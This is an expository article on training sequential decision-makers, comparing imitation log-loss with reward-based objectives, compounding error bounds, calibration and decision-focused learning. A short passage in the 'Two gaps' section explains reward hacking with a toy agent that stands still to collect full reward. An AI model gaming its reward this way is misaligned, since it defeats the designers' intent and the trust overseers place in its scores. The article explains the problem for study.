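# Surrogate and Outcome Objectives in Training Sequential Decision-Makers

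## Training on actions and training on outcomes

A sequential decision-maker is a program that takes a series of actions, each of which affects the situations that follow. Examples include programs that steer cars, play Go or write text one word-piece at a time. There are two main ways to train one. In imitation learning, the trainer records a person or another program doing the task and fits the new program to predict the recorded actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the trainer lets the program act, scores the results, and adjusts the program to make the behaviour behind good results more likely.

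Imitation is usually easier to run than training on outcomes. But imitation trains a driving program to predict what another driver would have done, while its users want it to keep the car on the road. So it matters how far accurate prediction leads to good outcomes, and how difficult it is to train on outcomes directly.

### States, policies and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a *state* $s$, which holds everything that bears on what can happen next, and it takes an *action* $a$. The environment then moves to a new state, perhaps at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. Running a policy from start to finish produces a *trajectory* $\tau$, the full list of states and actions, and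 the number of decisions in it is the *horizon* $H$. Every step carries a numerical *reward* $r(s,a)$, which may well be zero on most steps, and the total over the trajectory is the *return*. Chance makes the same policy earn different returns on different runs, so the usual yardstick is the average, the *expected return*:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

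The subscript matters: the average runs over trajectories that $\pi$ itself produces.

An imitator has to manage without the reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set the problem out in its standard form. A *demonstrator* (the literature often says "expert", though nothing requires it to be a good one) performs the task $n$ times, and the learner gets the states and actions but no rewards. *Behaviour cloning* treats these records as an ordinary supervised learning problem. Its most common version picks the policy with the lowest *log-loss*, also known as cross-entropy:

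$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{nH}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H} -\log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$$

Each term in the log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the recorded action. It is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so, as Foster and colleagues point out, the policy that minimises log-loss is the one that makes the recorded trajectories most likely. A cruder score is *accuracy*, the share of decisions on which the policy picks the recorded action.

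$L$ omits the reward, and it also gives equal weight to every action in the states the demonstrator reached. $J$ depends on the states the policy itself reaches, and an action matters only through its effect on the total reward.

Log-loss is therefore a *surrogate objective*, a quantity that trainers optimise because it is easier to optimise or measure than the goal. Expected return is an *outcome objective*, since it scores the results of the agent's own actions. Log-loss is easier to work with because the records exist before training starts and every action in them supplies a signal. With language models, it also takes less computation. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, note that a model can score all the tokens of a given response in one pass, whereas it has to generate a new response one token at a time. Estimating expected return requires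 new responses, and there are too many possible ones to enumerate, so the trainer samples some and averages their returns.

The term "surrogate objective" has a different meaning in two well-known RL algorithms, trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). There it refers to an approximation to expected return that holds near the policy that generated the samples. This approximation includes the reward, whereas the log-loss of behaviour cloning does not.

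### A walk along a ledge

A toy example shows how loosely accuracy and return can be related. An agent takes 100 steps along a ledge and earns 1 for each step that leaves it on the ledge. The demonstrator never steps off, so it earns 100.

Take first a policy that errs at random on 1% of steps. Its accuracy is 99%. If a slip costs only the step on which it happens, and the agent is back on the ledge for the next one, the expected return is 99. Now suppose that a slip is fatal, so the agent earns nothing from then on. To collect the reward for step $t$ it must have made $t$ good steps in a row, which has probability $0.99^t$, and the expected return is

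$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.99^t \approx 62.8$$

The chance of reaching the end is about 37%. The loss grows with the length of the walk, which is the simplest case of compounding error.

A different policy takes the right first step only 1% of the time and makes no mistakes afterwards. Its accuracy on the demonstrator's states is also about 99%, because it always gets the other 99 steps right. Where mistakes are fatal, it earns 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is 1.

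| Policy | Accuracy | Total log-loss over 100 steps | Return if a slip costs one step | Return if a slip is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random on 1% of steps | 99% | 1.0 | 99 | 62.8 |
| Right first step 1% of the time, then perfect | 99% | 4.6 | 99 | 1 |

Log-loss ranks the two policies correctly on the fatal ledge, but it ranks them the same way on the forgiving ledge, where they perform almost equally well. This is because the demonstrator never slips, so the recordings from the two ledges are identical, and nothing computed from them alone can reveal which ledge the agent will walk on.

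Researchers have used similar examples for years. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a "folklore" environment named CLIFF, in which a single mistake leaves the agent stuck in a bad state for good. It also describes LOOP, in which a mistake takes the agent to a state that no demonstration covers, where it may keep making errors until the episode ends. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) orders three small environments by whether the agent can undo a mistake in one step, in several steps, or never.

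In the forgiving ledge, the agent recovers from a mistake automatically, which these environments show is a generous assumption. Usually the agent has to recover by choosing a good action in a state where it has never seen the demonstrator. Behaviour cloning can therefore do badly even where one correct action would repair the damage.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model fits the scheme with little adjustment. It produces text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model is the policy, the token is the action, and the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The transition is simple because the current text and the chosen token completely determine the next state, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains for a single exchange with a user. If the model can run programs or search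 the web, results that it does not control are also added to the text, so its own choices no longer fully determine the next state.

The reward normally arrives at the end. In Han and Hu's formulation every token earns zero except the one that ends the response, which earns the score of the whole answer. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $R$ for the score, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{x} p(x) \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

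where $p(x)$ is the probability that the prompt is $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. This is the average score over prompts and over the model's own responses to them. The score can come from a *verifier*, a program or rule that marks a finished answer right or wrong, or from a person. Since people are slow and expensive, trainers often use a *reward model*, a network that they have fitted to human judgements. *Grader* will serve as the word for whichever of these assigns the reward.

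One can also treat the entire response as a single action. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) observes that training on human feedback generally does this. The expected score is the same either way, but treating each token as an action is more useful for comparing RL with imitation, because a language model's log-loss is a sum over tokens.

### Two gaps

People use words like "mismatch" and "misalignment" for two separate problems. One is the gap between the training loss and the reward. The other is the gap between the reward and what the designers want.

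A model can have a lower log-loss than another and still earn less reward. Suppose the recorded answer to "What is 17 times 6?" is "The answer is 102". One model nearly always replies "It comes to 102" and gives the recorded first word, "The", a probability of 1%. Another usually replies "The answer is 103" and gives the correct number a probability of 10%. If both predict the rest of the recorded answer perfectly, their log-losses on it are 4.6 and 2.3. The second model has the lower log-loss, but a verifier would fail it nine times out of ten.

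In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) complained that maximising the likelihood of human-written summaries treats an invented fact as no worse than an unusual synonym. It also pushes the model to give probability to every human summary in the data, including bad ones. Lambert and Calandra describe a more general mismatch between training and evaluation, where the loss applies to individual tokens but almost all evaluations of language models judge the entire output.

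An agent can earn the maximum reward without doing what the designer intended. In the ledge example, suppose the designer wanted the agent to reach the far end and assumed that rewarding each step on the ledge would achieve this. If standing still counts as a step, an agent that never moves receives the full reward of 100.

Stiennon and colleagues had to address a problem from an earlier project on human feedback. Hired labellers had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor, so the model had learned to satisfy the labellers rather than the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and kept checking agreement. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). But the policy still learns from a reward model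 rather than directly from the labellers, and Lambert and Calandra estimate that reward models are usually 60–75% accurate at best on new comparisons. Some of the shortfall is probably due to human disagreement rather than error, but it is hard to say how much.

The main reason to distinguish the gap between loss and reward from the gap between reward and intention is that they have different remedies. RL addresses the first by optimising the reward itself. It does not address the second, and can make it worse through reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

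The target of imitation has a similar weakness, even though imitation involves no written reward that an agent could exploit. Theorists try to bound the difference between the demonstrator's expected return and the learner's, which Swamy and colleagues call the imitation gap. If the demonstrator is mediocre, a learner can close this gap completely and still be no better than mediocre.

### From ALVINN to current practice

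Neural networks were steering vehicles by the end of the 1980s. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a small network that took in camera and range-finder images and output a steering direction. Pomerleau trained the first version without a human demonstrator, using 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, each labelled with the curve that would bring the vehicle back to the middle of the road. On new simulated scenes, the network came close to the correct curve about 90% of the time, and it drove a converted van along a 400-metre path at half a metre per second. A per-decision score of 90% is less worrying here than in the ledge example, because the network can correct slight steering errors when it receives the next image.

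In a 1991 follow-up paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau introduced a human driver, and the network learned from that person's steering in about five minutes of driving. He recognized that a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network never sees how to get back there. He therefore shifted each camera image sideways by various amounts to make 14 extra images, and calculated how the steering would have to change for each one. These images provided examples of recovery that the driver had never given, but the method was possible only because the geometry was simple enough to calculate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, repeats the warning that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot acts for itself.

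RL developed alongside imitation learning. In 1992, Williams published REINFORCE, an early policy gradient method, which raises the probability of sampled actions in proportion to the reward that followed. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) clearly demonstrated what RL can add to imitation with AlphaGo, the Go program described in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. They first trained a network on 30 million positions to predict human players' moves, and it reached 57.0% accuracy. They then trained a copy of it by having it play against its own earlier versions, with a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

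However, in the complete program, which searches through possible continuations, the imitation network was a better source of candidate moves than the RL network. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because humans choose from a varied range of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. RL had optimised the outcome of the network playing alone, which was only a proxy for the strength of the whole program.

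Language models were trained in much the same order. Stiennon and colleagues took a model that already predicted general text, fitted it to human-written summaries, and then applied RL against a reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times the size. Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, extended the method to a wide range of written instructions. It called the standard objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

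Developers now generally train language models in three stages, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes out as formulas. *Pretraining* minimises log-loss on every token of a very large body of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) minimises the same loss on example answers given their prompts, counting only the answer tokens, so it is behaviour cloning that starts from a pretrained model. The last stage is RL or a related method.

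The imitation stages remain very large. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes using SFT on more than 290 billion tokens to prepare the policy for RL. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the RL stage that follows SFT covers software engineering, mathematics, tool use, ordinary chat and safety in a single run. It samples 16 attempts per task and eventually allows each attempt to run to 64,000 tokens, which is 640 times the ledge's horizon if each token counts as a step.

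## Why log-loss stands in for accuracy in a single decision

Part of the gap between log-loss and outcomes exists even in a single decision. Suppose the horizon is 1, so the agent sees a state, takes one action and stops, with a reward of 1 if the action is right and 0 otherwise. This is classification, in which a program assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. Errors cannot compound, and the expected return is the accuracy, or the probability of choosing the right class. Even so, trainers almost always minimise log-loss rather than maximise accuracy directly.

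### Why counting mistakes gives no direction

A classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, computes a score for each input and predicts the label that matches the score's sign. The *0-1 loss* is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction. If the right label is +1 and the score is −2, raising the score to −1 brings the classifier closer to the right answer, but the loss stays at 1 until the score passes zero. The loss is flat everywhere except at this jump, where its slope is undefined. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and a flat loss gives no such direction. Other search methods do not easily avoid the problem. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) notes that finding the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample is computationally intractable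 for many useful families of models.

Log-loss replaces the step in classification error with a smooth curve. If the classifier turns a score $\alpha$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$ for the label +1, then its log-loss when +1 is right is $\ln(1+e^{-\alpha})$. This is about 2.13 at a score of −2, 1.31 at −1, 0.69 at zero and 0.13 at +2, and every increase in the score lowers it. The curve is also convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, so for models that are linear in their parameters, any local minimum is global. Deep networks lack that guarantee, but their log-loss still changes smoothly with the score.

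### What calibration guarantees

A smooth, convex loss could still lead to the wrong classifier, so theorists ask when minimising a surrogate also minimises mistakes. Suppose that in a given state the label +1 is right with probability $\eta$. If $\phi$ is the surrogate loss, the average loss at score $\alpha$ is

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

Bartlett and colleagues call $\phi$ *classification-calibrated* if, whenever $\eta$ differs from one half, the lowest average loss among scores that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest among all scores. A convex loss meets this condition exactly when it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative. Log-loss is therefore classification-calibrated, since its slope at zero is −1/2.

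A loss can look suitable and still fail this test. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to $e^{-2\alpha}$ when the score $\alpha$ is zero or negative and $e^{-\alpha}$ when it is positive. This loss is convex, decreasing and never below the 0-1 loss, but it has a kink at zero. When the likelier label has a probability between one half and two thirds, the score with the lowest average loss is exactly zero, which favours neither label.

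Calibration also says something about classifiers that only come close to the minimum. Let $R(f)$ be the error rate of a classifier $f$, and $R^*$ the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach, which is above zero if the labels are partly random. Write $R_\phi(f)$ and $R_\phi^*$ for the same quantities measured with the surrogate. Bartlett and colleagues, extending work that Zhang published in 2004, proved that

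$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big) \le R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*$$

where $\psi$ is a function that one can calculate from the surrogate. If the surrogate is calibrated, pushing the right-hand side to zero pushes the excess error rate to zero as well. For log-loss, $\psi(\theta)$ is at least $\theta^2/2$, so the excess error rate is at most the square root of twice the excess log-loss.

This bound is reassuring as the excess log-loss approaches zero but fairly weak before then. Suppose the label +1 is right 55% of the time and a model gives it a probability just below 50%. The model's log-loss is only about 0.005 above the minimum, yet it picks the less likely label and is right 45% of the time instead of 55%. The bound allows exactly this ten-point drop in accuracy. To guarantee a drop of no more than one point, the excess log-loss would have to be below 0.00005. Bartlett and colleagues show that the bound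 improves if states with nearly even odds are rare, as they probably are in many practical problems.

Log-loss is also a *proper scoring rule*, a property that calibration does not require. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probabilities. With two labels, the average log-loss of a forecast $p$ is $-\eta\ln p-(1-\eta)\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest when $p=\eta$. The same holds with any number of labels. Given enough data and a rich enough model, minimising log-loss therefore recovers the whole distribution, and choosing the most probable label is then the most accurate decision possible. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is calibrated but recovers only which of two labels is more likely.

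Expected accuracy is not a proper scoring rule. If one of two labels is right 70% of the time, a policy that samples its answers is right 70% of the time if it always chooses that label, but only 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$) if it samples from the true probabilities. So even a model with perfect log-loss has to pick the most likely label, rather than sample one, to maximize accuracy. In imitation learning, where the recorded action may be only one of several correct ones, minimizing log-loss recovers how often the demonstrator chooses each action, not which actions are correct.

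All these results assume the model can represent any function from inputs to scores. Bartlett and colleagues separate three sources of error: too little data, too narrow a family of models, and the use of a surrogate. Calibration deals only with the surrogate. If the family is too narrow to reach the lowest possible log-loss, the right-hand side of the inequality stays above zero, and the model in the family with the lowest log-loss may not be the most accurate.

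A learner that minimizes log-loss can choose the less accurate of two models. Suppose the first model gives the right label a probability of 51% on every input, and the second gives it 99% on nine inputs in ten and 40% on the rest. If there are only two possible labels, the first model is always correct and the second is correct 90% of the time. But their average log-losses are 0.67 and 0.10, so the learner picks the second.

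### Expected reward is smooth but hard to climb

The expected reward of a policy that assigns probabilities to actions changes smoothly as those probabilities change, so in principle a trainer could maximise it directly, without a surrogate. Chen, Gummadi and colleagues (2019), in *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making*, examined the most favourable case, where the data list the reward of every action in every recorded state and the agent has nothing to explore. Even then, they found two obstacles, both caused by the *softmax*, the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities. It gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

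One obstacle is that expected reward has plateaus. When a softmax policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, small changes in the scores barely change the probabilities, so the gradient is close to zero. This is harmless if the action is right, but if it is wrong, training barely corrects it.

The expected reward can also have many local maxima, even with one state and fixed rewards. In Chen and colleagues' construction, five actions have feature values of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and rewards of 1, 2, −1, 2 and 1. Each action's score is its feature value multiplied by the model's single weight. When the weight is zero, all the actions are equally likely and the expected reward is 1. As the weight moves away from zero in either direction, the expected reward rises to a peak of about 1.11, at ±1.38, then falls back towards 1. Joining $t$ copies of this problem gives $5t$ actions, $t$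 weights and $2^t$ local maxima, so a problem with 50 actions and ten weights can have 1,024 local maxima.

The peaks in this example are equally high, although Chen and colleagues observe that a small change could raise one above the rest. The example is also a worst case. The best actions give a reward of 2, but a model with one weight cannot concentrate probability on either of them, so part of the difficulty comes from the model's limited flexibility.

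Chen and colleagues' remedy is very similar to log-loss. They first add a small bonus, with weight $\tau$, for spreading probability over several actions. With $K$ actions, optimising for this bonus as well lowers the reward by at most $\tau\ln K$. Maximising the total is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, where $p$ gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$ and $r$ is its reward. The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and depends on their order. They reverse the order to $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$ and add a squared-error term. The resulting loss is convex in the model's scores. It is also calibrated, because if a policy's loss is within a given distance of the minimum, its reward-plus-bonus is at least as close to the best possible.

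Apart from a constant, the reversed divergence is the policy's log-loss averaged over actions drawn from $p$. If only one action earns a reward and $\tau$ is small, $p$ puts nearly all its probability on that action, so the average is close to the ordinary log-loss on it.

Chen and colleagues then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Maximising expected reward directly gave a test error of 19.9%, compared with 10.4% for log-loss and 10.7% for the reversed divergence. Direct training also had the highest error on the training images, which suggests that the difficulty was in optimisation rather than generalisation. But in a much longer run, every method except squared error reached about 6.5%. The advantage over expected reward was also small on a public version of the task that records the reward of only one action per image. With the most data,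 a tuned mixture of the surrogates and expected reward had an error of 6.36%, against 6.66% for expected reward alone. The evidence that expected reward is slow to optimise is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces a worse final classifier.

### How the best loss depends on the training that remains

Osband (2026), in *Planning to Learn*, offers an explanation of the slowness. Let $p$ be the probability that a classifier gives to the right label, and let $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be its log-odds. Training on an example pushes $z$ up, and the choice of loss determines how hard. Since $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$,

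$$\frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d\ln p}{dz}=\frac{p(1-p)}{p}=1-p$$

The *exact policy gradient* is the gradient of expected accuracy, computed by summing over all the labels instead of sampling some. It weights each example by $p(1-p)$, while log-loss uses $1-p$. Both push $z$ in the same direction on any one example, so they differ only in how much weight they give each example relative to the others.

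Osband considers two examples whose right labels have probabilities 0.9 and 0.01. The policy gradient gives them weights of 0.09 and about 0.01, so it pushes nine times as hard on the one that is nearly solved. Log-loss gives them 0.1 and 0.99, and pushes about ten times as hard on the other. Which is better depends on how much training is left. Suppose the trainer can add a fixed amount to the log-odds and must spend it all on one example:

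| Log-odds to spend | Gain in $p$ for the example at 0.9 | Gain in $p$ for the example at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2.4 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

Favouring the easier example, as the policy gradient does, is the right choice near the end of training. Earlier on, it puts too much weight on immediate gains, because the harder example improves little at first but has much more room to improve.

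Training on log-loss can produce much higher accuracy than optimising accuracy directly. Osband trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, for 30 passes through ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At the same learning rate (the size of each training step), the exact policy gradient reached an expected accuracy of 4.2%, while log-loss reached 62%. The usual explanations for difficulty in RL do not apply, since the network saw every example, received its reward immediately and sampled no actions.

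Log-loss has its own blind spot, which Osband brings out by rewriting it as an integral:

$$-\ln p = \int_0^\infty \big[1-\sigma(z+s)\big]\,ds, \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Log-loss is the total error that an example would accumulate if its log-odds rose at a steady rate forever. Because it assumes endless training, it gives the most weight to the examples furthest from being right, including those that the remaining training cannot fix. In a simplified model with one example at even odds and 99 that cannot be fixed, at most 1% of the effort goes to the fixable example.

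Osband's *horizon loss* stops the integral at $H$, an estimate of the training that remains. (This $H$ counts progress in log-odds, not decisions in a trajectory.) After rescaling, its weight on an example is

$$\sigma(z+H)\,(1-p)$$

which is the remaining error multiplied by the probability the example could reach in the time left. When $H$ is large this is almost the log-loss weight, and when $H$ is zero it is the policy-gradient weight. Osband sets $H$ to the sum of the learning rates still to come, multiplied by a constant. On ImageNet this raised expected accuracy from 62% to 67.5%. Part of that increase came from more confident probabilities, which leave the chosen label unchanged. The share of images for which the top label was right rose less, from 67.4% to 69.6%. Meanwhile, the log-loss on test images got worse, going from 1.47 to 1.77.

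If log-loss wastes effort on hopeless examples, adding more of them should widen the gap between log-loss and the horizon loss. Osband tested this by replacing a fraction of the training labels, but none of the test labels, with random wrong ones. The horizon loss beat log-loss by 3.3 points of top-label accuracy with 10% of labels wrong, and by 7.3 points with 50% wrong. On MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits, even the exact policy gradient beat log-loss on average when at least a fifth of the labels were wrong. The reason was visible on MNIST with 30% of labels wrong, where the network trained with log-loss gradually memorised the false labels, while the one trained with the horizon loss ended up giving them about a third as much probability.

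The exact policy gradient's failure on ImageNet is more certain than the size of the horizon loss's advantage. Osband did not tune the shared learning rate for each method, but the policy gradient stayed below 5% accuracy at every rate tried across a hundredfold range. Osband chose the horizon loss's constant using test accuracy, with no separate validation data, and log-loss did best at the edge of the range of learning rates tried, so a rate outside that range might have improved it. The main comparison also keeps the learning rate fixed, while practitioners commonly reduce it during training. When the rate was reduced, the horizon loss's gain in top-label accuracy shrank to about 0.6 points, and switching from log-loss to the policy gradient for the last tenth of training did slightly better than the horizon loss. On MNIST, the exact policy gradient caught up with log-loss after 100,000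 steps, much as expected reward did in Chen and colleagues' longer run, but neither result shows that it would catch up on ImageNet.

The weight $p(1-p)$ also appears when language models learn from pass-or-fail rewards, where $p$ is the probability that the model solves a given problem. The trainer usually has no correct answer whose probability it can raise directly, and must estimate $p$ from sampled attempts. This makes the weighting of log-loss harder to reproduce, although some RL methods do aim to maximize the likelihood of success.

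### When a better forecast leads to a worse decision

In classification, the prediction is the decision. Many other systems forecast a quantity, such as the travel time on each road, and pass it to an optimiser that chooses the action. Developers usually train the forecaster on its prediction error alone, but *decision-focused learning* trains it on the quality of the resulting decisions.

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey of the field, use the example of a bag with room for one of two items, worth 2.5 and 3. Consider two possible forecasts of those values:

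| Forecast values | Sum of squared errors | Item chosen | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 3 | 1.00 | Second | 0 |
| 2.8 and 2.7 | 0.18 | First | 0.5 |

The second forecast is much more accurate, but its small errors reverse the order of the items. The first forecast's large error makes no difference because it lowers the value of an item that the optimiser should reject anyway. A perfect forecast always gives the best decision, as Mandi and colleagues point out, but a more accurate forecast can still lead to a worse decision.

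Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, measure a forecast by its regret, which they call the SPO loss. If $c$ lists the true costs, $\hat c$ the forecast costs, and $w^*(\cdot)$ is the decision that the optimiser makes from a list of costs, then

$$\ell(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

The SPO loss is the true cost of the chosen decision minus the true cost of the best one. One example fits straight lines to the curved costs of two roads, using 20 data points. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so they give the wrong road over a range of conditions. Lines fitted to the SPO loss look nothing like the data, but they cross where the true costs do and give the right road at every data point.

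Optimising the decision brings back the problem this section began with. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that the 0-1 loss is a special case of their loss, and Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025), in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, describe regret as flat almost everywhere with sudden jumps. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) gives an example with two items worth 0.8 and 0.4. If the initial forecast ranks them wrongly, training on regret never changes it, because the gradient is zero, whereas training on a surrogate gradually corrects the order. Elmachtoub and Grigas also train on a convex surrogate, SPO+, which reduces to the hinge loss when there are two labels.

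Decision-focused training helps most when the model is too simple for the data. If the data's distribution is fully known and the model is unrestricted, least squares also leads to the best decisions, provided that the true average costs have a single best decision. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's experiments with a linear model, the advantage of SPO+ generally grew as the true relationship became less linear. Liu (2026) adds in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* that training on prediction error can do better when the model family contains the true relationship. Regret is the same for all forecasts that lead to the same decision, so it discards information about the size of the errors, and a forecaster trained on it may need more data to learn as well as one trained on prediction error.

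## How per-step errors turn into lost outcome over a sequence

A mistake in a sequence of decisions can reduce the return beyond the step where it occurs, because it changes the states in which the agent makes its later decisions. This is why errors on 1% of steps reduced the return on the fatal ledge by 37%. In 2010 theorists showed that a policy that disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $H$ steps can lose up to about $\varepsilon H^2$ in return. This became the standard argument against behaviour cloning. A 2024 result weakens the argument considerably for policies trained on log-loss, but under conditions that do not always hold.

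### The cost of one wrong action

Write $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator's policy and $\pi$ for the learner's. Let $V^*_t(s)$ be the reward that the demonstrator would collect on average from step $t$ onwards, starting in state $s$. Let $Q^*_t(s,a)$ be the same average if the action at step $t$ is $a$ and the demonstrator chooses every action after that. Then $V^*_t(s)-Q^*_t(s,a)$ is the cost of a single departure from the demonstrator's behaviour. The *performance difference lemma*, which Swamy and colleagues trace to work by Kakade and Langford in 2002, adds up these costs to give the whole loss:

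$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(V^*_t(s_t)-Q^*_t(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

To prove it, let $J_k$ be the expected return when the learner takes the first $k$ actions and the demonstrator takes the rest. Then $J_0$ is the demonstrator's return, $J_H$ is the learner's, and the gap between them is the sum of the differences $J_{t-1}-J_t$ from $t=1$ to $H$. For both $J_{t-1}$ and $J_t$, the learner takes every action before step $t$ and the demonstrator takes every action after it. Only action $t$ is taken by a different policy, so the difference is the average return lost when the learner takes that action instead of the demonstrator, in the states that the learner reaches. Barua and Khodadadian (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, state the lemma for any two policies, even in an environment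 whose rules change from step to step.

The ledge is a simple check. If a slip is fatal, a policy that slips at step $t$ loses the rewards for that step and all later ones, a total of $101-t$. A policy that slips on 1% of steps is still on the ledge at step $t$ with probability $0.99^{t-1}$, so its expected loss is $\sum_t 0.99^{t-1}\times 0.01\times(101-t)$, or 37.2. This agrees with the return of 62.8 calculated earlier. On the forgiving ledge, each slip reduces the return by 1, so the expected loss is 1.

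The lemma also holds with the roles reversed. If $V^\pi_t$ and $Q^\pi_t$ are the same quantities with the learner in charge of the later steps, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(Q^{\pi}_t(s_t,a_t)-V^{\pi}_t(s_t)\big)\right]$$

Here the average is over the demonstrator's trajectories, which are the recorded ones. But how much a mistake worsens the outcome now depends on how the learner behaves afterwards, possibly in states that no recording covers.

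### The quadratic bound and where it is tight

Suppose that each step pays between 0 and 1 and that the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with it at step $t$ of the demonstrator's trajectory, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these over all steps. In the reversed lemma, agreement costs nothing and a disagreement costs at most $H$, so

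$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t H=\varepsilon H^2$$

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) established that the lost outcome can grow quadratically with the sequence length $H$. One factor of $H$ is the number of steps at which a mistake can occur, and the other is the maximum loss from a single mistake.

If the total reward of a trajectory is at most $R$, the same argument gives a bound of $RH\varepsilon$. A task with a single pass-or-fail score at the end has $R=1$, so the bound is $H\varepsilon$. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) derives this bound by adapting Ross and Bagnell's proof. Long outputs still require a very low error rate for the bound to be useful. With an error rate of 0.1% per token, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible loss, after 1,000 tokens and so no longer guarantees anything.

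A three-state example attains the quadratic bound exactly. In the start state, the demonstrator's action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a good state, where every step also gives 1. Any other action gives 0 and leads to a bad state, where every step gives 0. Both states are permanent. A learner errs at the start with probability $p$ and copies the demonstrator perfectly in the good state, so its average error rate over the $H$ decisions on the demonstrator's trajectory is $\varepsilon=p/H$. With probability $p$ it loses the entire return of $H$, so its expected loss is $pH=\varepsilon H^2$. With $H=100$ and $p=0.1$, a policy that is 99.9% accurate loses 10% of the return on average.

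*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) uses a similar environment for tasks that run forever, where a *discount factor* $\gamma$ just below 1 makes each later reward count for a little less. From the start state, the demonstrator chooses the better of two permanent states 90% of the time, and the learner 85%. The rewards in these states are 1 and −1 per step, so the learner's loss relative to the demonstrator is $\gamma/(10(1-\gamma))$, about 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and about 100 when it is 0.999. Yet the policies differ only in the start state, which has weight $1-\gamma$ in the demonstrator's state distribution.

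Lost return also grows quadratically with trajectory length when mistakes are spread evenly over the trajectory, as long as they are rare. On the fatal ledge, a policy that slips on 0.1% of steps loses 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as much. Growth slows once the policy is likely to slip at least once in the trajectory, because the agent cannot lose more than the whole return.

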